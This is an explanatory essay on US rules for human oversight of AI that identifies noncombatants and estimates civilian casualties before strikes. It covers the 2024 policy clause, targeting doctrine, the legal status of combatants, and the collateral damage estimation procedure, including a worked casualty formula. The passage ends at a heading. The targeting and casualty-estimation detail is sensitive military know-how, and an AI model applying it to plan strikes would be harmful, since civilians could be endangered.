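# Human oversight requirements for military AI that identifies noncombatants and estimates civilian harm

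## The American rule of 2024 and the decisions it governed

Before an armed force fires a missile or drops a bomb on a chosen target, someone has to judge whether noncombatants are present and how many civilians the strike may kill or injure. In American military usage, a noncombatant is someone forces may not attack. Most are civilians taking no direct part in the fighting, but the term also covers medics, chaplains and fighters who are wounded, captured or surrendering. Artificial intelligence (AI) software now helps with these judgments, for example by finding and counting people in drone video.

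In October 2024 the White House issued the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) alongside a presidential memorandum on AI and national security. The framework's noncombatant clause barred agencies from using AI to estimate casualties before a strike unless they had rigorously tested the AI and the estimates were overseen by trained, responsible people. The rule was executive policy, not a statute, and it lasted until June 2026.

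### The stages of a strike

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) sets out the cycle American forces use to plan strikes, which has six phases that can overlap. First, the commander sets objectives and gives guidance on targets. Second, staff develop targets by studying the adversary's facilities, units and people, then vetting and validating each candidate. They also keep a separate no-strike list of protected places such as hospitals and schools. Third, they match weapons to targets and estimate the effects, including harm to civilians. Fourth, the commander approves, rejects or amends the list of targets and assigns forces to it. Fifth, units plan and carry out the strike. Sixth, staff assess the results.

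The estimate of civilian harm formally belongs to the third phase, where it is called collateral damage estimation. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, trained and certified personnel normally do this work, at various levels of command, to characterize the risk for a commander. The Joint Chiefs also say that where noncombatants may die, the decision to strike must not rest on "quantified casualty estimates alone". If the expected harm exceeds a regional command's criteria, the target goes up to the Secretary of Defense or the President. The estimate therefore helps the commander weigh civilian harm against military advantage, and it helps determine who makes the decision. If the estimate is too low, the decision may be made at a lower level of command than it should be.

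Staff update the estimate later in the cycle, when they assign forces. In dynamic targeting, the fast procedure for targets that turn up during current operations, they estimate collateral damage again in the same step as choosing the weapon. This step follows positive identification, the required degree of certainty that a target is lawful. The Joint Chiefs of Staff caution that each estimate of effects holds only for one pairing of weapon and target, and that fairly minor variations can make it inaccurate.

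AI is used at several of these points. The most fully described public example is the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI targeting platform, for which Palantir is the lead software integrator. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an analysis by the Washington research institute CSIS, explains that computer-vision models find possible targets in live satellite or drone video and mark them with a yellow box. Analysts review and validate the labels. An algorithm proposes and ranks available weapons, which users can compare by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user can then order the strike and watch its effects on the same screen. Officials quoted in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons in the campaign that began on 28 February 2026. The Brennan Center, a law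 and policy institute, adds that the Pentagon has reportedly also used AI to evaluate whether strikes are legal.

Public sources are less clear about whether the software also produces the casualty estimate. CSIS mentions automated counting of people in images and a display that includes civilian populations, but its non-exhaustive list of Maven's baseline capabilities does not include collateral damage estimation. In *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, CNA, a research organization that studies military operations, proposes software that would alert forces when passers-by come near a target or when something has changed since the staff made their estimate. Even without a dedicated estimation function, a detection model shapes the estimate if an analyst enters its head count.

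### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Maven is an AI decision-support system, which means it gives people information, predictions or recommendations for a decision but does not itself release a weapon. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, defines such systems loosely as software that uses AI tools to "ingest, generate, share, and act upon information". An autonomous weapon system, by contrast, is a weapon that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention" by an operator, according to the Pentagon definition quoted by Human Rights Watch (2023).

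Admiral Brad Cooper, the commander of American forces in the Middle East, placed the Iran campaign on the decision-support side of this line. In a March 2026 statement, which CSET reproduces, he said that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when. That assurance does not cover how much of the information behind a decision comes from a machine. An officer who approves a strike on a house because the screen shows nobody else inside has made the final decision, but has based it on information from software. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) raises the same doubt about operators who approve a system's final output without examining the data and assumptions behind it.

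American policy has handled AI in weapons separately from AI that informs human decisions. Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), governs autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapons, and the 2024 Framework left AI in such weapons to that directive. Breaking Defense's *How new White House AI memo impacts, and restricts, the Pentagon* interpreted the new policy as placing no significant new limits on autonomous weapons and concentrating on AI that people use to analyze information and make decisions, including decisions to use lethal force.

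Which rule applies depends on where the software is used, which can produce odd results. A model that spots people in video would fall under the noncombatant clause when a planner uses it on a screen, and presumably under the directive when a manufacturer builds it into a munition. The second case is uncertain because the sentence that assigns weapons to the directive comes at the end of the list of "high-impact" uses and does not expressly lift the earlier prohibitions.

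### The clause, phrase by phrase

The clause is on a list of things that agencies may not use AI "with the intent or purpose" of doing. Leaving aside its conditions, it forbids using AI to "determine collateral damage and casualty estimations, including identifying the presence of noncombatants", before a strike.

"Determine" is the hardest word to interpret. On a narrow reading, AI determines an estimate only when its output is the estimate, with no contribution from an analyst. On a wider reading, AI determines an estimate whenever it sets some part that the staff then adopt. The rest of the document somewhat favors the wider reading. Two other items have explicit limits. The item on immigration forbids a "final determination" by AI, and the item on intelligence reports covers only analysis based solely on AI outputs. The noncombatant clause has no such limit. It also presupposes people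 who are responsible for the estimates, which would be strange if it covered only estimates that no person had made.

The argument does not settle the matter, because the drafters also had wording for mere influence, and the high-impact list covers AI that "controls or significantly influences" an outcome. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* quotes similar language from House members drafting later rules for targeting software, who referred to systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on force. An agency that wanted to keep a tool outside the noncombatant clause could have argued that its analyst determined the estimate and the software only informed it.

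"Collateral damage and casualty estimations" covers damage to civilian objects, such as homes or a water plant, as well as deaths and injuries. The phrase is not limited to the formal procedure of the third phase, so it also covers a hurried estimate in dynamic targeting. The clause does not cover a commander's decision to strike after receiving an estimate of, for example, five civilian dead, because that decision is a judgment of law and policy. It does not directly cover the selection of targets either. The 2024 Framework lists software that classifies a man as a suspected terrorist separately, among its high-impact uses, although classifying him this way also removes him from the count of noncombatants.

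The phrase "identifying the presence of noncombatants" extends the rule to finding people in an image, which comes before any calculation of what a weapon will do to them. Without the phrase, an agency could have classed this task as ordinary intelligence work. The extension is sensible because errors at this stage carry through to the harm estimate. If the software misses a family in a building, the estimate will be zero even if every later step is correct. For the same reason, the phrase has to cover a finding that nobody is there, which is more dangerous when wrong than a finding that somebody is.

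The phrase "prior to kinetic action" limited the clause to estimates made before the use of physical force. The clause did not cover software that counts civilian deaths afterwards, in the assessment phase, or estimates for a purely digital attack. The phrase set no minimum interval, so the clause applied whether an estimate was made weeks or seconds before a weapon's release. A footnote exempted AI in controlled testing, so developers could try out an estimation tool before it met the clause's conditions.

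The testing condition called for "rigorous testing and assurance". Testing measures how a system performs against stated requirements, and assurance is the documented argument, backed by evidence, that the system is fit for a stated use. Both had to relate to the system's "well-defined uses", so good results in spotting vehicles in a desert would not justify using the same tool to count people in a city. Both also had to continue across the systems' "entire lifecycles", since an update or a new theater of war can change how a model performs. The wording repeats that of the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States announced in November 2023.

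The oversight condition called for "trained personnel who are responsible for such estimations" and who exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care". It made these personnel responsible for the estimate, which is narrower than responsibility for the strike. The clause joined the oversight and testing conditions with "and", so a tool had to be both well tested and overseen by responsible personnel.

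### A permission in a list of prohibitions

The clause forbade AI estimates unless both the testing and oversight conditions were met. It was one of nine items listed as prohibited uses, alongside a ban on removing the human "in the loop" from actions critical to a presidential decision on nuclear weapons. Breaking Defense counts the nuclear item among the few blanket bans and treats the casualty item as a restriction with requirements attached. The item on intelligence reports was also conditional, barring agencies from circulating analysis based solely on AI without sufficient warning to the reader.

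Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center, writing in Just Security in October 2024, judged most of the prohibitions "very narrowly scoped". That is fair to the noncombatant clause in one respect, since it required no change from an agency that already tested its software and kept trained analysts in charge. But listing the clause among the prohibitions did have consequences, above all for waivers. Under the 2024 Framework, an agency's Chief AI Officer could waive one or more of the minimum practices for high-impact AI, for up to a year at a time, after finding in writing that a practice would increase certain risks or unacceptably impede critical operations. Liang (2024), in *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security*, notes that no waivers were available for prohibited uses, so even a command under time pressure could not obtain an exemption from testing its estimation software. The practical effect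 of this restriction is uncertain, because the agency itself judged whether its testing had been rigorous.

The minimum practices were much more detailed than the clause. An agency had to write a risk and impact assessment showing that AI suited the task better than the alternatives, and it could not use the AI if the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks. It also had to document, as far as practicable, whether its data covered the range of real-world inputs the system might encounter. Other practices related directly to the clause's subjects, including one on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence or one's own judgment.

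| Subject | Noncombatant clause | Minimum practices for high-impact AI |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Rigorous, within defined uses, over the whole lifecycle | In a realistic context; no use if the test does not confirm the intended performance |
| Independent review | No mention | By a body not directly involved in development, to the extent practicable |
| Training | "Trained personnel" | Training on the specific product, its limits and expected failures; assessment of operators |
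| Overreliance | No mention, unless "judgment and care" implies it | Processes, including training, against automation bias |
| Waiver | None | One year, renewable |
| Start | No grace period stated | Within 180 days, that is by 22 April 2025 |

These practices seem to have applied to casualty estimates too, although the 2024 Framework did not list them among the uses it presumed to be high-impact. The list was expressly non-exhaustive, and agencies had to check every use of AI against a general definition, which covered AI whose output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision that could create significant risks to, among other things, human rights or safety. A casualty estimate that weighs heavily in a decision to bomb a building seems to meet that definition. A principal basis need not be the only one, so an agency would have had a weak argument for exempting the estimates on the ground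 that military doctrine forbids deciding on the numbers alone.

The better reading is that the practices did apply wherever the estimate carried real weight, which was for the agency to decide. The document's separate categories might suggest that a prohibited use cannot also be high-impact. But once an agency had met the clause's two conditions, the use was no longer prohibited, and nothing in the text then took it out of the high-impact category. On this reading, a Chief AI Officer could have waived, say, the independent review of an estimation tool, but the clause's own demands for testing and oversight would still have applied.

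### What the clause left undefined

The clause did not specify how much testing was enough, what error rate was acceptable, what the test conditions should be, or who should do the testing. Strictly, it called for testing without calling for a passing result, as the minimum practices did. The requirement to pass has to come from the word "assurance", since nobody can honestly argue from bad results that a tool is fit for use. Just Security describes a more definite rule proposed in a 2026 Senate bill, which would require AI systems for the use of force to make errors no more often than trained human operators.

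The clause defined the personnel requirements almost as loosely. People who estimate collateral damage normally have training and certification in that work, but the clause did not specify whether they also needed training in the software. An analyst may know blast effects thoroughly without knowing that a particular model tends to lose track of people under trees. The clause also did not specify whether the responsible person was the analyst, a supervisor or the commander.

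The clause required "appropriate" care but set no minimum time or maximum workload, so an overseer who wanted more time had no number to cite. According to CSIS, American forces struck 1,000 targets with Maven's help in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, or one every 86 seconds on average. That average understates the time spent on each target, because teams work in parallel and can prepare planned targets in advance.

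Leaving such things open has some justification, since one error rate would hardly suit both a tool that counts people in open country and one that infers how many are inside an apartment block. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, told Breaking Defense that the memorandum balanced clear limits against rapid adoption, and that the department had decades of experience in designing policies for safe use. But the 2024 Framework left agencies largely to set the standards themselves. They were to write their own training requirements and, within 270 days, update their data policies to address standards for evaluating AI. The American Civil Liberties Union objected, in a statement that Liang quotes, that the policy for the most part let agencies "decide for themselves" how to mitigate the risks. Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former White House lawyer, pointed out in Just Security that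 the memorandum required no reports to Congress. Outsiders could not enforce the rule in court either, because the document expressly created no rights against the government.

The clause no longer binds American forces. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded and replaced the October 2024 memorandum "and associated guidance". It does not name the 2024 Framework, but officials wrote the Framework to carry out the earlier memorandum, and the government published the two together, according to EPIC, an American privacy organization.

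## Who counts as a noncombatant, and what a machine can see of it

NSPM-11 ended the noncombatant clause but did not change the law that determines who is a noncombatant. That law comes from treaties, chiefly the Geneva Conventions of 1949 and their Additional Protocol I of 1977, and from custom, meaning practices that states follow because they consider them legally binding. It classifies people by their role and by what they are doing at a given moment. Cameras and radio intercepts do not directly record either, so the case for human oversight of AI estimates depends largely on how much anyone can infer about a person's legal status from such recordings.

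### Combatants, civilians and noncombatants

For wars between states, Additional Protocol I defines combatants as members of the armed forces other than medical personnel and chaplains. Combatants have the right to take a direct part in hostilities, so the enemy may not punish them merely for fighting, but it may attack them, even when they are asleep. Civilians are people outside the armed forces, except inhabitants who spontaneously take up arms against an invader. Military medics and chaplains fit neither definition, and the enemy may not attack them while they keep to their medical or religious duties.

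Civilians are harder to identify in wars against non-state armed groups. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in the *Civilian person* entry of its online casebook, defines a civilian in these wars as anyone who belongs neither to a state's armed forces nor to an organized armed group. But armed groups seldom publish rosters, and lawyers disagree about what makes someone a member. *Totality of the Circumstances* (Krebsbach, 2017) contrasts the ICRC's view with that of the Law of War Manual, the Pentagon's legal handbook. Under the ICRC's view, people lose civilian status when they take on a "continuous combat function", a lasting role in the fighting. The manual accepts a wider range of signs of membership, according to an essay from the Reiss Center on Law and Security at New York University. This wider range addresses a perceived imbalance, since a state's soldiers are lawful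 targets even in supporting roles, while the ICRC's test protects an armed group's support staff.

Under the Protocol, civilians lose their protection "for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". An act counts as direct participation under the ICRC's guidance only if it is likely to cause military harm or to kill or injure protected people. It must also cause that harm directly and be meant to help one side against the other. Planting a roadside bomb counts, for example, but not growing food that fighters later eat.

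Fighters gain protection when they are hors de combat, or out of the fight. The term covers those who are in the enemy's hands, who clearly express an intention to surrender, or who are incapacitated by wounds or sickness, provided they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape. The Protocol forbids attacking anyone the attacker recognizes, or in the circumstances should recognize, as hors de combat.

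The American term "noncombatant" does not match these categories because it depends on whether forces may attack the person now. It includes a wounded infantryman, though he remains a combatant under the Protocol, and excludes a civilian while he is laying a mine, though the Protocol still classes him as a civilian. The White House used the word in this sense in its 2013 guidance on counterterrorism strikes, which added that being a man of military age near a target did not make someone a combatant. American lawyers also speak of "unprivileged belligerents", fighters who lack the combatant's legal right to fight. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law objects to a similar label, "unlawful combatants", on the ground that this third category creates the legal gap it is supposed to fill.

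The difference between noncombatants and civilians affects what an estimate must include. The noncombatant clause covered finding medics and wounded soldiers, but the treaty rule of proportionality, which limits incidental harm, mentions only civilians and civilian objects.

### The duties that depend on status

Under the rule of distinction in Article 48 of the Protocol, the warring parties must at all times distinguish civilians from combatants and direct their operations only against military objectives. The Pentagon's manual, in a chapter reprinted in *Read-Ahead Packet Law of Armed Conflict* (2024), describes distinction as requiring the parties "to apply certain legal categories". Someone therefore has to classify people before an attack, usually with incomplete information.

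Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the targets are not civilians and do not have special protection. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is unlawful. If they still doubt whether someone is a civilian, Article 50(1) requires them to treat that person as one. As worded, this rule does not cover doubt about whether a known civilian is taking part in hostilities, or whether a known soldier has surrendered. Under the ICRC's guidance, civilians are also presumed not to be taking part when there is doubt, but that guidance does not bind states.

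How much verification is feasible depends on the circumstances and on "the information and means available at the time", as Algeria declared when it joined the Protocol (text reproduced by WIPO). Better technology can therefore make the duty to verify more demanding. If a drone can safely watch a house for ten more minutes, or software can search last week's footage of it, the attacker may have to use them. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) adds that armed forces cannot excuse poor verification by citing time pressure they created by adopting faster AI tools.

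Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* argues that an attacker's duty to verify targets must include steps to ensure that the AI system used is accurate and reliable. This seems right, because an output of unknown reliability is weak evidence about a target. But a commander can hardly test a model during an operation, so most of that work has to happen before anyone fields it. The commander still has to verify the particular target. *Designing Lawful Military AI* (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025) says that responsibility for complying with the law "cannot be outsourced to technology".

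The United States has not ratified Additional Protocol I, but a 2026 article in Lawfare describes the duty to verify as customary law that binds it anyway. The rule on doubt is less clearly customary. Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, law professors at West Point, call the question unsettled in Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023). They note that even the ICRC's study of customary law leaves the presumption out of its formal rules, and that the commentary is only sympathetic to it.

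### The American position on doubt

When the Pentagon first published the manual in 2015, it denied that customary law contained any presumption of civilian status. According to Nasu and Watts, the Pentagon argued that a presumption would demand more certainty than war allows, and that defenders might exploit it by mixing fighters with civilians, which would put civilians at greater risk. A critic in Just Security noted that the 2015 manual also left target verification out of its list of example precautions.

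The Pentagon reversed its position in an update to its Law of War Manual on 31 July 2023. Under the new text, commanders and other decision-makers "must presume that persons or objects are protected" from attack unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. Caroline Krass, then the department's general counsel, described this as a legal duty in Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual*. She also announced a new section on verifying targets and said that the law still allowed timely decisions based on good-faith assessments. According to a footnote in the manual, the presumption does not bring courtroom rules of evidence into combat.

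Nasu and Watts think "presumption" is the wrong word. The diplomats who drafted Article 50(1) replaced "presumed" with "considered", partly so that ordinary soldiers could understand the rule. The treaty rule also applies only when there is doubt, and Britain narrows it to "substantial doubt". The American text has no such limit, so Nasu and Watts read it as requiring soldiers to treat everyone as a civilian until information shows otherwise.

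That breadth may burden a soldier under fire, but it works well for software because a developer can make "protected" the default label and require positive evidence to change it. To follow the treaty wording, the developer would first need a way to detect doubt.

Military lawyers had a more practical complaint. One wrote in the same Articles of War series that doubt "almost always exists in targeting operations" and that the manual did not specify how much certainty would overcome the presumption. Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War*, found that the update significantly changed the department's reading of the law but left confusion about how to implement it.

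The 2023 text appears to remain in force. *When Intelligence Fails* (Orenstein, 2026) cited it as current in March, and the Pentagon does not seem to have published a later revision. NSPM-11 does not affect the text on its face, because it rescinded a 2024 memorandum that came after the text and that the text does not depend on. It is less certain how faithfully forces apply the text. In *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026), Human Rights Watch reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replaced the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force, and argues that this undermined legal oversight of combat.

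American forces also apply an operational standard called positive identification, which comes from policy or rules of engagement. The rules-of-engagement card that American ground troops carried in the 2003 invasion of Iraq defined it as reasonable certainty that the proposed target was a legitimate military target. The 2013 counterterrorism guidance was stricter and required near certainty both that the target was present and that no noncombatants would be killed or injured. Neither document gave a percentage for "reasonable certainty" or "near certainty".

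What troops have to identify depends on the mission. If the rules of engagement declare an enemy force hostile, troops need only establish that someone belongs to it. The Department of Defense's *DoD Law of War Manual* (2015) permits attacks on combatants even when they are asleep or standing in a mess line. If no force has been declared hostile, troops usually have to judge conduct, such as whether someone is attacking or about to attack.

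Positive identification also applies only to the intended target. An analyst can be quite certain that a commander of an armed group is in a courtyard without knowing anything about the four people beside him.

### From sensor data to legal status

Sensors record shapes, heat, movement, the locations of phones, and who called whom. AI models turn these data into labels such as "adult male" or "armed", or into scores for how closely someone resembles known fighters. Human Rights Watch cites Israel's Lavender as an example of a system that classifies people. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, conclude from reports on Israeli operations since October 2023 that such systems are increasingly used in identifying, selecting and nominating targets.

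None of these labels is a legal category. To classify an "armed adult male" as a "combatant", someone has to make an assumption about why people in that place carry weapons.

Suppose a drone films a farmer walking along the edge of his field with a rifle. A model may correctly label him as armed, but in many rural areas people carry rifles against thieves or wild animals, and having one is not direct participation in hostilities. The rifle is still evidence, because the Protocol expects even fighters who cannot otherwise distinguish themselves from civilians to carry their arms openly during an engagement and while visibly deploying for one. If the farmer fires at a patrol, he becomes a lawful target. If he then goes home, the label "hostile" is still correct if he belongs to an armed group. Otherwise he regains his protection and the label becomes out of date, though lawyers disagree about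 exactly when.

When a fighter surrenders, earlier evidence about his status can become outdated within seconds. The uniform, location and earlier conduct that made him a lawful target have not changed. The new evidence is a gesture, such as raised hands, that a distant overhead camera may miss. Software that tracks him from frame to frame may keep his old label until something triggers a new classification. The rule for people who may be civilians does not protect him, because he is plainly a soldier. His protection depends on whether the attackers recognize, or should recognize, that he has surrendered.

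Better cameras would not help a machine determine the legal status of a cook at a military base. An enlisted cook in a state's army is a combatant, but a civilian contractor working beside him is not, although the contractor may die in a lawful attack on the base. A cook for an insurgent group generally remains a civilian under the ICRC's view but may count as a member of the group under the American view. A cook's status therefore depends on enlistment or a contract and, in the insurgent group's case, also on which legal theory is applied. Two allied armies could label the same training image differently and each be correct under its own doctrine.

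The status of a teenager carrying containers to a car depends on what is in them and what they are for. Containers of water, cooking oil, fuel and explosives can look alike from above, and American analysts mistook water containers for explosives before a strike in Kabul in August 2021. Even knowing that the containers hold fuel may not be enough, because fuel for a family's generator has nothing to do with hostilities, and fuel for an armed group's depot may be too remote from any attack to count as direct participation. Carrying explosives to people who are about to plant them probably counts. The teenager's age gives him no legal immunity if he takes a direct part in hostilities, but it makes an innocent errand more likely.

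### Whether a score can settle status

These cases support an argument that a statistical score cannot settle who is a noncombatant:

1. Whether forces may attack a person depends on the person's role, conduct and situation at that moment, judged against legal categories.
2. A model receives only observable signs, such as shapes, movements and communications records.
3. People with different legal status can produce the same signs.
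4. At best, therefore, a score estimates how often people with similar signs have a given status.
5. The law requires a decision about this particular person, by people who have done everything feasible to verify the target.

A score can therefore be evidence of status, but reading it off a screen is not enough to meet the legal duty. Human Rights Watch similarly argues that the law requires qualitative judgments about context, and that operators who cannot detect unreliable inferences end up judging a picture of events they cannot check. The estimate in the fourth step may also be poor. Assaad and Dorsey consider it almost impossible to assemble a dataset that captures every aspect of a battlefield.

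Human analysts also infer status from indirect signs. An analyst who watches the farmer sees the same video, compares him with men she has seen before and makes a guess. She cannot see the cook's contract either. This is legally acceptable, since the standard in the American manual is a good-faith judgment on the information available. Another contributor to the Articles of War series, quoting his own earlier article, writes that forces may sometimes attack targets "despite the existence of some doubt". If indirect evidence were unacceptable in principle, hardly any air strike would be lawful. A well-tested model might also make fewer mistakes than a tired analyst.

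This reply defeats any argument that rests on indirect evidence alone, but it has less force against the point about verification. An analyst who is unsure about the farmer can wait to see where he goes, ask for another camera angle or call someone who knows the valley, and Article 57 requires such steps when they are feasible. A simple classifier only returns a score. Newer software narrows this gap. Human Rights Watch notes that armed forces are building large language models into intelligence platforms to query many sources, and such a system could also look for missing evidence.

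Article 57 places the duty on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and they cannot pass it to a program, however capable. The argument therefore supports requiring people to judge what the AI reports, as the noncombatant clause did, but it does not support banning scores. Human Rights Watch goes further, calling for a moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until states adopt new rules. Justifying that also requires evidence about how people treat scores in practice, including whether they check them.

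### Putting a number on doubt

An armed force could answer the military lawyers' complaint by choosing a number. Let *p* be the probability that a person is a lawful target, and assume that testing has shown the model's probabilities to be accurate, so that nine in ten people with a score of 0.9 really are lawful targets. Let *L* be the harm of attacking a protected person and *M* the harm of sparing a lawful target. The expected harm of attacking is (1 − *p*)*L*, and the expected harm of holding fire is *pM*. Attacking does less expected harm only if

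*p* > *L* / (*L* + *M*).

The threshold is 0.9 if wrongly attacking someone is nine times as bad as wrongly holding fire, and 0.99 if it is 99 times as bad.

The formula reflects part of what states do. According to Nasu and Watts, Norway's military manual weighs the degree of doubt against the consequences of not attacking. Sparing a man who may be about to detonate a bomb could have far worse consequences than sparing a possible courier, so the threshold for attacking would be lower for the suspected bomber, and no single number would suit both cases.

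The formula also lets a large enough military gain outweigh a civilian's protection. The rule of proportionality permits a similar comparison for incidental harm to bystanders, but the law does not allow forces to attack a civilian deliberately because the expected gain is high.

A probability also does not show how much evidence supports it. One blurred image and a week of observation might both produce a score of 0.9. With only the image, another hour of watching could easily change the score, and the duty to verify would require that hour if it were feasible. Even accurate scores would lead to many errors across a large number of attacks. If forces attacked 1,000 people who each had an accurate score of 0.9, about 100 of them would be people protected from attack. Each decision is judged legally on the information available at the time, so this total would not make every strike unlawful,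 but the officials who set the threshold would have known to expect roughly that many errors.

A numerical score works better as a minimum requirement. Software could be set to nominate no one below a given score and to leave everyone above it to human judgment, so that no officer could treat the score as sufficient. In a harm estimate, the safer default is to count everyone as a noncombatant unless an analyst has positively identified them as a lawful target. Article 50(1) supports this default because it requires attackers to consider people civilians when their status is in doubt, without limiting the purpose. The American presumption gives less support because it concerns protection from being "made the object of attack", and bystanders are not the object of the attack. Under this default, an unidentifiable figure in the video raises the estimate and may move the decision to a higher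 level of command.

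## How civilian harm is estimated before a strike, and what AI contributes

American forces estimate civilian harm with a set procedure that relies on lists, maps and tables. The fullest public description is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009). A revised edition (2015) keeps the same five levels of analysis. Defense Daily reports that a later version is classified, so some of the details below may have changed.

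Analysts can follow the procedure by hand or with software, and they already had approved programs for it in 2009. The arithmetic is simple, so AI matters mainly because it can supply the inputs, such as what a building is used for and how many people are near it.

### No-strike lists

The Joint Chiefs of Staff divide the protected places that can go on a no-strike list into two categories. Category I, the more sensitive, includes embassies, places of worship, hospitals, schools, refugee camps and dams that could flood civilian areas. These places normally form the core of the list. Category II places, which include homes, markets, utilities and food stores, may or may not be listed. A building of unknown function belongs to Category II, so analysts treat it as protected until they learn more.

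The list depends on people reporting places accurately. Aid groups and other governments can nominate sites, but a street address is of little use because analysts need precise coordinates and a boundary. A command may add an at-risk site before verifying it. Commands must update their lists at least once a year and check each target against the latest version before an attack.

A hospital or school can lose its protection if the enemy uses it for military purposes, usually only after the enemy has ignored a warning. The regional commander or a designated representative then has to change the building's status before a strike, except for urgent targets or when troops are under fire.

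A place can also be protected without being on the list. Analysts therefore have to look for unlisted sites in images no more than 90 days old, or 180 days if nothing suggests that the area has changed. A school that opened in a disused warehouse four months ago could be missing from both the list and the images.

### The five levels of analysis

Analysts first confirm that someone has positively identified the target. They then draw a hazard area around it, with a radius that depends on the weapon, and look for protected people and places inside. If they find none, they rate the target "low" and stop. Otherwise, they rate it "high" and move to the next level, where they consider a narrower choice of weapons or tactics.

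| Level | What analysts consider | Basis of the hazard area |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost any conventional weapon in the American inventory | Less than a 10 percent chance of serious or fatal wounds to a person standing in the open |
| 2 | Precision-guided weapons as a class | As for Level 1 |
| 3 | A particular warhead and fuze | As for Level 1 |
| 4 | The construction of nearby buildings, with the warhead set to explode underground or inside the target | Less than 1 percent structural damage to nearby buildings |
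| 5 | The number of civilians and other noncombatants likely to be killed or injured | A casualty estimate |

People can therefore still be at risk when the rating is "low". Someone standing just outside the line at Level 3 could face a nearly 10 percent chance of a serious or fatal wound.

Analysts normally produce a casualty figure only at Level 5. Some targets always reach that level, including "dual-use" targets, which serve both military and civilian purposes. For other targets, a "low" rating at an earlier level ends the analysis. If software or an analyst overlooks an apartment block at Level 1, the analysis may end before anyone estimates how many of its residents the strike could kill.

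### A worked estimate

At Level 5, analysts measure the floor area within the hazard area and look up how many people such a building usually holds. Each regional command has tables of population density for different building types, with separate figures for day, night and special events. By 2015, commands were setting priorities for these tables with Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a government research center. The formula for each building in the 2009 instruction is

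casualties = (affected area in square feet / 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor.

The casualty factor is 0.25 for buildings that only the outer half of the hazard area touches, and 1 for all others. Analysts add up the results, include any civilians they know the enemy has forced to act as human shields, and round the total up to a whole number.

Suppose a building near a target has 1,000 square metres of floor, all in the outer half of the hazard area, so a quarter of its occupants would be casualties. The figures in this example are invented.

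| Label given to the building | People per 100 square metres | Expected occupants | Expected casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 0.5 | 5 | 1.25 |
| School | 20 | 200 | 50 |

If the building is labeled a warehouse, the estimate is about one expected casualty, which the official worksheet would round up to two. If it is labeled a school, the estimate is 50, which is 40 times the unrounded warehouse figure. A 20 percent error in the floor area would change the school's figure by only ten, and moving the building into the inner half of the hazard area would multiply either figure by four.

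The time of day can matter as much as a building's label. A table may list a school as nearly empty at night, although families displaced by the fighting may be sleeping in its classrooms. The Joint Chiefs tell analysts to use current intelligence instead of the table where it gives a better figure, but analysts can do this only when such intelligence is available.

The largest error would be to mistake the school for a barracks and target it. The worksheet covers places around the target, plus the target itself if it is dual-use. If analysts have classed the target as purely military, the worksheet includes only human shields among the people inside, so the total would leave out the pupils.

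### Who approves the strike

In the 2009 procedure, analysts compared the total with a "noncombatant and civilian casualty cutoff value" set in the rules of engagement. A strike above the cutoff needed approval from the Secretary of Defense or the President, unless they had delegated that authority. If the cutoff had been ten, for example, a commander could have approved the strike near the "warehouse" but would have needed higher approval for the one near the "school".

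The Pentagon removed the cutoff value from its doctrine in 2018, according to Defense Daily. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, a former adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, argued that this took away a "forcing mechanism" for discussing how much civilian harm was acceptable. But commanders may treat a fixed number as an allowance and feel less need to reduce harm that falls below it. Under the regional commands' criteria in the 2018 targeting doctrine, the estimate still helps determine who decides whether to strike.

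### What the method leaves out

The Joint Chiefs warn against treating the results as "ground truth" or presenting them as an expected "casualty count", and they list several limits of the method. Analysts do not count unknown passers-by, such as pedestrians and people in cars, though they should account for predictable gatherings such as rush-hour traffic or a soccer match. The calculations assume that weapons work as designed. The underlying data mostly describe soft soil on flat or rolling ground, so effects in a desert or jungle may differ. When the Joint Chiefs wrote the instruction, researchers had not worked out the effects of debris thrown by a blast, though troops had seen it seriously endanger civilians.

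The procedure also does little to prevent misidentification of targets, which may be the most common cause of collateral damage. In 2009 the Joint Chiefs noted that recent reports from operations attributed most collateral damage incidents to misidentification. A better calculation of blast effects would not have prevented those incidents.

Comparing estimates with what happened after a strike could show where the method errs. Defense Daily quotes an argument that this could remove false concern where estimates are too high and correct them where they are too low. The comparison would require good records of civilian harm, but the Department of War's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026) says that work on a central repository for them stalled in fiscal year 2025, when the department ended the project to build a data platform. The same records could have helped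 developers check AI estimates against real outcomes.

### From the estimate to the proportionality judgment

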